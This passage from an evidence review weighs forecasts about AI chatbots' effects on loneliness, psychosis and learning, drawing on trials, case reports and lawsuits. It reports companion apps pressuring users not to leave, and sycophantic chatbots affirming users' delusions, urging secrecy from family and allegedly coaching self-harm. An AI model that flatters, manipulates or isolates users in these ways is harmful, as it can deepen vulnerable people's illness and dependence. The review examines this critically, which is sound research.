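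The link from chatbot use to lower well-being was much weaker. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent one standard deviation less time with others had well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives about 0.03 standard deviations, the drop in well-being that less in-person time could explain (Zhang and colleagues estimate 0.02). Heavy use at the start of the year did not by itself predict significantly lower well-being at the end.

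Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's social life shrank. People with few friends may have used Character.AI more from the beginning. Also, 63 percent of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and many had left the website where the team recruited them. Those who returned had initially been less intensive users with lower well-being. The team adjusted for this, but adjustment can't show what happened to the 743 people who dropped out. Some may have made friends and lost interest, and others may have been too unhappy to answer.

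Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. Someone who has few friends and needs support would probably have low well-being even without chatbots.

### Seeing a chatbot as human

Guingrich and Graziano think that a chatbot's influence depends on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. A person who treats Replika as having a mind uses the same social habits with it as with people, so habits practiced with Replika should carry over to their friendships. Some users might become warmer, and others might get used to a partner who never objects.

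In a 21-day trial of Replika, people who wanted company more at the start saw the chatbot as more human (a correlation of 0.40). Lonelier people did not (0.03), so wanting company seems to matter more here than lacking it. People who saw the chatbot as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.52), mostly for the better. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health did not change more than other people's.

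These correlations may not reflect an effect of chatbots. In the comparison group, participants who saw human qualities in their word games also reported that the games had affected their social lives more (0.33). In the earlier survey, the correlation between seeing the chatbot as more human and rating it as more beneficial was 0.52 among Replika users and 0.50 among non-users, who had never had a relationship with a chatbot. This link must come at least partly from people's general attitudes to AI.

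Sahandi and Banks found that people can form a deep bond with an AI without believing it has a mind. In their survey, people with a closer bond felt much more cared for and connected within it, but were about as lonely overall as those with a weaker bond. A user can therefore sincerely say that a chatbot meets an emotional need and still be lonely.

How people see chatbots may also depend more on the person than on the product. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions chat with a generic chatbot once a week for a month. By the third week, their views of it had moved close to their views of their own companions. This suggests that people carry their way of relating to chatbots from one product to another, and that restricting only companion apps would leave many such relationships with general assistants in place.

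### Losing a companion

Users sometimes lose a companion overnight because the company changes it. In 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic content from the app after the Italian authorities acted over children's possible exposure to adult content. Guingrich and Graziano write that many users felt their chatbot's personality had changed, and that for some it was like a breakup. The authorities meant to protect children, but the change hurt adult users, whom nobody seems to have considered.

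De Freitas's review describes a comparison of Reddit posts before and after this change with posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and more often described the companion as completely lost. People who regarded their chatbot as an attachment partner, whichever company made it, were the most likely to write this way and to long for the old version. But people who weren't upset by the change had little reason to post, so the comparison can't show how common such grief was.

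In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they rated, including a favorite app or a car, and only a pet ranked higher. The mourning ratings are forecasts, so the impact bias may have inflated them. The Reddit posts are better evidence that the grief is real, but neither the posts nor the survey shows how long it lasts.

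Grief is also different from dependence, since many people grieve for a friend they could live without, and someone can depend on a chatbot they would be relieved to give up. Aalto University describes interviews with 18 users that suggest how attachment may turn into reliance. Participants often started using a companion when they were lonely, bereaved or going through a breakup, and their reliance could gradually deepen, much as it does between people.

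Companies can encourage dependence, which few intuitive forecasts considered. According to De Freitas's review, an audit of five major companion apps found that all five used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. One chatbot replied to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with the general public, such messages kept people chatting longer. De Freitas argues that they work by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, so a user may stay out of guilt as well as for comfort. If he is right, people would spend some of the time they could have spent with friends looking after an AI. He proposes tests of this idea but does not report any.

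### Why minutes, weeks and a year give different answers

| Time span | Source | Compared with | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | Their own feelings just before | Less lonely |
| One week | De Freitas and colleagues | Their own feelings before each chat | Less lonely after each chat |
| Two weeks | UBC News | Students writing in a journal | No difference |
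| Three weeks | *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | People playing word games | No difference in loneliness |
| Four weeks | Fang and colleagues | Other styles of chatbot | No difference between styles, but heavier users did worse |
| One year | Folk and Dunn | People whose use rose less | Lonelier on one measure but not on another |
| One year | Zhang and colleagues | Lighter users and people who had quit | Slightly lower well-being |

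The studies in the table differ in what they measured, what they compared the chatbot with, and who took part. These differences could produce the pattern in the table even if the effect of chatbots never changed, so the table doesn't show that the same person would feel better on the first day, get used to the chatbot within a month and be lonelier by the end of the year.

Studies of single chats measure how lonely people feel at that moment, while the longer studies mostly measure how lonely they are in general. If a chat lowers loneliness by six points for two of a person's 16 waking hours, the average fall over the waking day is 0.75 points. In the week-long experiment, 5.9 points amounted to 0.20 standard deviations, so 0.75 points is about 0.025 standard deviations. The Replika trial could reliably detect only effects more than ten times that size. A chatbot could therefore comfort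 people every evening without measurably changing their answers to a monthly questionnaire.

The comparison is also harder for the chatbot over a longer period. Sitting alone with nothing to do for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so a chat easily did better. Over two weeks, students in the comparison groups could see friends, watch films and sleep as usual, so the chatbot had to provide a benefit beyond those of ordinary life.

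The year-long studies did not assign people to use chatbots, so differences in who chose to use them can distort the results. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot more after a breakup and still be lonely months later because of the breakup.

A real change over time is still possible. Friends may take months to stop inviting someone who keeps declining, so a four-week trial would miss it. Only the year-long studies could detect this kind of displacement, but they are also the most exposed to selection bias.

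### How the two forecasts fared

As the hopeful forecast predicted, AI companions reduced loneliness during a chat and for some time afterwards. The effect was modest (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations) and has not clearly led to less loneliness over weeks. The mechanism behind this forecast is also the best tested, since changing only the chatbot's instructions changed how much it helped. But in the most direct test of whether companions can replace human company, a randomly chosen student helped more than the chatbot.

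So far, there is less evidence that AI companions make users lonely or dependent than public worry suggests. Heavy use often goes with loneliness and dependence, but no study has yet shown that it causes them. The only estimate of the effect of displacement is about a tenth the size of the benefit from a single chat, but the first concerns general well-being and the second a passing mood, so they are hard to compare. These averages can't rule out severe harm to a few people, such as the deaths and delusions that families and journalists have linked to chatbots.

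The evidence is least clear on which users benefit and which are harmed. In the Replika trial, the 31 participants with the poorest mental and social health did not report a larger social impact than the other 47, although critics expect vulnerable people to be affected most. These groups are too small to settle the question, and the trial did not select people who were already seeking a companion.

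An experiment on existing users would be more informative. Like Allcott and colleagues in their Facebook study, researchers could pay a random half of a sample of heavy Character.AI users to stay off it, in this case for several months, and track how much time both halves spend with other people. Results from the early weeks would be hard to interpret, because people who had just lost a companion might be grieving for it.

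## Delusions and self-harm among chatbot users

Some psychiatrists fear that a chatbot will help someone lose touch with reality, a condition called psychosis, which is a rarer and more severe harm than loneliness or dependence. In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions, or false beliefs held whatever the evidence, in people prone to psychosis. He had no verified cases. He had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

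He also invented examples of such delusions. In one, a person stays up all night with a chatbot, works out how to save the planet from carbon emissions, and emails the idea to Al Gore.

Two years later, after news reports of a series of real cases, Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the hypothesis looked "uncomfortably prescient". But the cases could match the forecast even if chatbots didn't cause them.

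### How agreement could feed a delusion

The predicted process starts when someone prone to psychosis tells a chatbot a slightly odd idea, perhaps that a news story contains a message for them. Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users (sycophancy), a tendency Østergaard blames on companies using user feedback to improve them. The person returns with a bolder version of the idea, and the chatbot agrees again. A friend would eventually object or go to bed, but the chatbot keeps responding at any hour. The belief grows unchallenged until the person reaches a crisis.

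In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), Østergaard extends the forecast to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He thinks chatbots harm people in this state mainly by matching their excitement, keeping up with their racing thoughts and reducing their sleep. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues add that chatbots also make things up, which could give someone false evidence for a false belief.

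Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom of psychosis rather than a cause, because people who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others and search for explanations of what they are experiencing.

### What psychiatrists have described

The case closest to the forecast involved a Danish student in his twenties with no recorded personal or family history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians, much like the person in Østergaard's example, and entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months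 after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

The patient is sure this would never have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrist agrees, and so does Østergaard, who co-wrote the case report and is therefore judging his own forecast. But nobody can know what the man would have done that spring without a chatbot, because he was also finishing a thesis while a close relative was dying and both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill.

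Other case reports are harder to interpret because the patients had more obvious reasons to be ill. *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first such reports, describes a 26-year-old woman who thought she could communicate with her dead brother. She was short of sleep and taking medication for depression and ADHD. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania followed drug use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had read chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) had already been diagnosed with psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

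These reports show that a chatbot can agree with a delusion and that a patient can take this seriously. They can't show that chatbots raise the rate of psychosis, because some users would become psychotic anyway. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a survey in which 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, used AI for mental health advice. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 people of that age become psychotic each year whether or not they use AI. Among a million of them, 220,000 would use AI for mental health advice, and 66 of those users would become psychotic by coincidence and could be the subjects of sincere case reports.

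### Cases in medical records

Medical records at least show how many patients the cases come from. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (about 1.3 in 10,000) had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of these cases and was the subject of the delusions in 21 percent, which leaves about four patients in whom the chatbot might have set off the illness.

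The researchers found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. Delusions often incorporate the technology of the day, so a patient's belief that ChatGPT is sending secret messages doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the illness.

Twenty-four of the 28 chatbot cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after that date. Harm from flattery could explain the difference, but many more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to ask about them.

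Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbots seemed to have made 38 of the patients worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of those 38 cases involved delusions. That is about 2 in 10,000 of all the patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

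Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the young Danish man's story supports this view. The man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. He contacted a journalist about six months after his discharge, after reading an article about AI and delusions.

The psychiatrist John Torous has the opposite impression. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), he recalls expecting a wave of patients at his Boston clinic that never came. Doctors who don't ask about chatbots will miss the link, but they would still notice a large rise in psychotic patients.

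### The users OpenAI flags

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

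OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something rare will raise false alarms. If 1 in 10,000 users were psychotic and the system classified 99 percent of both psychotic and non-psychotic users correctly, then among a million users it would flag 99 of the 100 who were psychotic and 9,999 who were not. Only about one in a hundred flagged users would be psychotic. OpenAI published no error rates, so the real proportion could be much higher than this, or lower.

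Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users with delusions or self-harm would not measure the harm ChatGPT causes, because it would include people who were already ill when they started using it.

### How chatbots answer delusional users

Several research teams have tested whether chatbots agree with delusions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elaine Shen and colleagues tried three versions of ChatGPT on 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. All three versions often answered the psychotic statements inappropriately or only partly appropriately. GPT-5 did better than the free version, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*.

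OpenAI reported far better results. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 92 percent of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the version released two months earlier. But OpenAI wrote the standard and used its own software to score the answers. Clinicians who rated some of the answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. Both sets of results may also be out of date, because companies replace their models often.

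The forecast depends more on how a chatbot treats a slightly odd idea than on how it treats an obvious delusion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users became steadily more delusional. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the users only hinted at. Østergaard got a similar result when he pretended to be manic. ChatGPT wrote him a pitch for a cryptocurrency that followed the planets, but it described the danger accurately when he explained what he was doing. He admits that he was trying to prove a point.

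An analysis of delusional users' real conversations found that chatbots often reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). Together these studies give good evidence for one step in the predicted process, that the chatbot agrees with the user. They don't measure how much this agreement changes the user's beliefs, which the next section covers for ordinary users.

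### Deaths and lawsuits

Most accounts of deaths come from journalists and families. Aarhus University describes two press reports about men aged 35 and 56 with a history of mental illness, whose delusions involved ChatGPT and ended in fatal events. Østergaard says such outcomes are very rare.

Suicide may involve a different process from delusions. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a 29-year-old American woman confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even a chatbot that never agreed with a false belief could do harm if a user confided only in it. But the story can't show whether she would have told a person or nobody at all without ChatGPT.

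On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, coached people to kill themselves and helped plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

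OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate it. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

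The states still have to prove these allegations, and a verdict would not settle whether chatbots have increased the number of suicides or psychotic episodes. The suits rest on consumer protection law, so a state could win by showing only that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety.

### Why a trial would miss a rare harm

If chatbots caused a psychotic episode in 1 user in 10,000 each year, a year-long trial of 1,000 users would have about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of including no episodes caused by chatbots. Among a billion users, the same rate would harm 100,000 people a year.

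| Users in the trial | Chance of seeing no case | Highest rate that seeing no case would leave plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column gives the case rate at which a trial of that size would have a 5 percent chance of including no cases. A trial of 1,000 users with no cases would therefore be compatible with three million cases among a billion users. The four-week ChatGPT trial in the previous section had 981 participants.

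Detecting an effect in a real trial would be harder, because people also become psychotic without chatbots. If 3 in 10,000 people become psychotic anyway and chatbots raise this to 4 in 10,000, a trial would need about 550,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Facebook deactivation experiment had 19,857 participants in total. Researchers would also have to include the people most at risk, whom they usually exclude for good ethical reasons.

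The same arithmetic helps in judging the fact that Torous has not seen a wave of cases. If all its patients used chatbots, a clinic that normally sees 12 new cases of psychosis a year would see 16, which could look like ordinary variation. A country with 10,000 new cases a year would see more than 13,000, an increase that people would notice. His experience is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but a single clinic could miss a rise of a third.

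### What could show that chatbots raise the rate

Researchers could use national health records to test whether new cases of psychosis rose faster in the age groups and regions that took up chatbots first, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that got Facebook at different times. Other changes in those groups and regions, such as in drug use, could still mislead the researchers.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated messages could show whether heavy use came before or after the first symptoms, which patients and relatives may misremember. But a study of patients alone leaves out users who stayed well, so it can't show how often chatbot users develop these symptoms.

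Chatbot companies are in the best position to run an experiment. OpenAI could release a less agreeable model to a random group of users a few months before everyone else, and compare signs of psychosis in that group with those in a group still using the old model. Two groups of 550,000 would make up less than 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. Outside researchers would need to check the results against medical records, with users' consent, because delusional users who dislike the new model may take their ideas to a rival chatbot. The experiment would test whether a chatbot's agreement harms users, but not whether they would be better off without chatbots.

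### How Østergaard's forecast did

Østergaard was probably right about the direction of the effect for people who are already becoming psychotic. The case reports, the Vanderbilt records and the tests of chatbots all fit the idea that a chatbot's agreement makes delusions worse. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and the Danish man's case is the strongest example so far.

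He did not predict how common the harm would be. In records from two hospital systems, it appeared in one or two of every 10,000 psychiatric patients, which is probably an undercount.

He was partly right about who is at risk. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) found that young adults at risk of psychosis were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with chatbots, though a single survey can't show whether the risk or the experiences came first. At Vanderbilt, 61 percent of the patients with chatbot-related psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29 percent of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about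 what is happening to them.

Østergaard advises people who know they are prone to psychosis or bipolar disorder to be very careful with chatbots, but many of the Vanderbilt patients would have had no reason to think that the warning applied to them.

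## Thinking, skill and judgment in users of AI assistants

Far more people use chatbots for homework, code and advice than will develop delusions about them. They mostly use AI assistants, meaning general chatbots and agents for getting tasks done. Optimists expect assistants to make people more capable. Critics expect users to lose skills they no longer practice, or to misjudge their own conduct because a flattering assistant keeps telling them they are right.

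Optimists and critics can both be right about the same person. A student who writes with ChatGPT may hand in better essays all term and then write a worse one in an exam without it. People who forecast that AI will "improve" or "ruin" writing often don't say whether they mean writing with the tool or without it.

### AI tutors

Sal Khan, the founder of the online lesson provider Khan Academy, made one of the boldest hopeful forecasts in June 2024, when he called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education has ever seen (Cardoso-Silva, 2026, *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*). By April 2026 he was saying that AI tutoring had been a "non-event" for many students.

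His reasoning was plausible. Human tutors raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student per year (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). A chatbot can also find a student's mistake and explain the missing step, and each reply costs almost nothing.

A chatbot can teach about as well as a human tutor, at least for an hour. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly students, a practice test for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. It then randomly assigned them to spend an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, before a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and the difference between AI and human tutors was under one point. But the study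 dropped sessions in which students made little effort, as many do in ordinary classrooms.

Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Within each school, they randomly chose the grades in which struggling students would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research.

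Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but on two out of every three practice days the median student did not write to it at all. Only 14.5 percent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that keen students can already use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". Khan's forecast describes keen students much better than the median student.

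In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan focuses on a larger figure, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate covers the whole program, including ordinary practice problems, so it doesn't show that the AI tutor added anything.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which students gained much more. It covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in about half their math lessons. The teacher set the goals, pairs of students worked through the material with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

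Students who were already better at math gained more, by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting ability. A student one standard deviation above average would therefore gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below average about 0.06. This result gives little support to optimists' hope that cheap tutoring will mostly help students who cannot afford a human tutor.

An AI tutor seemed to do harm at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses in fall 2025. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online coursework 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but this is weaker evidence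 because the difference could more easily be due to chance.

Few students used the tutor, so the explanation can't simply be that it did their thinking for them. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it. If use was equally rare in the matched sections and only users were harmed, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. Differences in how the two small groups of instructors grade or teach are a likelier explanation. The trial was also a poor test of AI tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the tutor in the mode that guides students instead of answering them directly.

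*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in which instructors built their own tools. The researchers randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using AI immediately or a term later. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

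The trial compared each class's scores with those from earlier terms, so it relies on the exams staying equally hard. As planned, the team excluded classes whose teaching or exams had changed during the study, but excluding classes after random assignment can reintroduce selection bias.

| Trial | Who decided how students used the AI | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Instructors, with tools they designed | +0.32 |
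| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Teachers, in lessons for pairs of students | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Students, during required practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Mostly students, whenever they liked | −0.37 on final grades |

The trials in the table differ in country, age, subject and length, so the better results when a teacher directs the use of AI tutors may not come from the direction itself. In an experiment that varied only the rules for using the tutor, students did better with fewer rules. Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, had 334 university students study for a test that paid for good results. Students with free access to an AI tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read on their own first. These students had a reason to learn, so they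 may have needed less direction than bored 12-year-olds.

Teachers' use of AI can also affect students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant. Students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial also scored lower on their final exams.

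### METR's test of programmers' forecasts

Studying people at work is a fairer test of the hope that AI will make them more productive, because most workers can keep using the tool. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI coding tools and collected forecasts of the result. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude models from early 2025.

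The table applies the forecasts and the result to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

METR (2026) restates the margin of error as 102 to 139 minutes. The trial had only 16 developers, so the slowdown might have been tiny, but the results rule out the speedups that the experts and the developers expected.

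The developers' estimate afterwards is the most surprising result, because by then they had worked both with and without AI. The psychologists in Hutcherson's study similarly misjudged social changes they had just lived through. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Working this way may have felt faster because it was less tiring. The developers' mistaken estimate is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers report how much time AI saves them.

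The result applied to people who knew their projects extremely well and so had little to learn from an assistant. A newcomer to the same code might have worked faster with one.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both margins of error included the possibility of no effect.

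The random assignment no longer worked as intended, because developers could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would otherwise take 20. Some potential participants declined to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The tasks and people missing from the trial were probably the ones that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger than its estimates.

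Rob Bowley, in *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), objects to posts that reported the 18 percent figure as a finding, since METR itself had called the data unreliable. But the data suggest that developers have some idea where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 12 percent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall.

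The tools have improved a great deal since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, so participants could not withhold the tasks AI does best. They had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between models, not the total gain from using AI.

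Evidence from inside an AI company also points to a large speedup. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the company's models instead. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found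 most informative.

People who forecast in early 2025 that AI would speed up expert programmers were wrong about the tools they were asked about, but probably right about the tools of a year or two later. A forecast about "AI" without a date could therefore count as either a success or a failure. The hopeful forecast about students overestimated the gains from AI tutoring, which have ranged from none to about a third of a standard deviation. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained the most, and at Maryland, first-generation students appeared to lose more than twice as much as others.

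Khan was also only partly right about how AI would help students. He imagined a private tutor for every student, but the largest gains came from tools that teachers had built into their courses. None of the programming studies measured whether developers became better programmers.

### Students who lose the tool

To find out whether using AI weakens people's abilities, researchers have to test them without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a study of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on the exam that followed, which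 everyone took without AI.

The version that gave hints raised practice scores even more, by 127 percent, but did not improve exam scores. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it did not clearly lower them either. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who got hints thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Like METR's developers, both groups judged the tool by how the work felt.

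A much larger study in China followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. According to aiX Weekly (2026), students who took up AI scored 18 percent higher on homework and finished it about 30 percent faster, but within six months their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. The researchers attributed roughly 80 percent of the decline to students who had AI do their homework. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the researchers suggested AI gives students a "deceptive sense of fluency".

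The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, and students who are losing interest in school may be more likely to have it do their homework. But the exam results agree with Bastani's trial, which assigned access to the chatbot at random.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for Stanford in November 2026, describe another way to avoid the selection problem. Students on an online math platform could easily paste text problems into ChatGPT, but not problems with graphs. After ChatGPT came out, they spent less time practicing text problems than graph problems, and did worse on text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in motivation would have affected both types of problem, so it can't easily explain the gap.

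The Stanford team found only 52 studies among 1,686 papers that were good enough to test cause and effect. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand something than when they used it to produce work, but neither use improved learning consistently. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more without learning more. Few studies followed students for long, so nobody yet knows whether the gains or losses last.

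### Doctors, programmers and writers

Doctors who use AI are more like Bainbridge's plant operators, since they already have the skill and may lose it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy in four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors were experienced and still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients, compared with 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

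If AI caused the drop, doctors missed a growth in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier, before the clinics adopted AI. But every clinic in the study adopted it, so there was no comparison group. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may miss more.

Even when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found growths in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This makes deskilling a less certain explanation, because either the AI failed to make up for the doctors' lost skill, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much AI erodes that performance.

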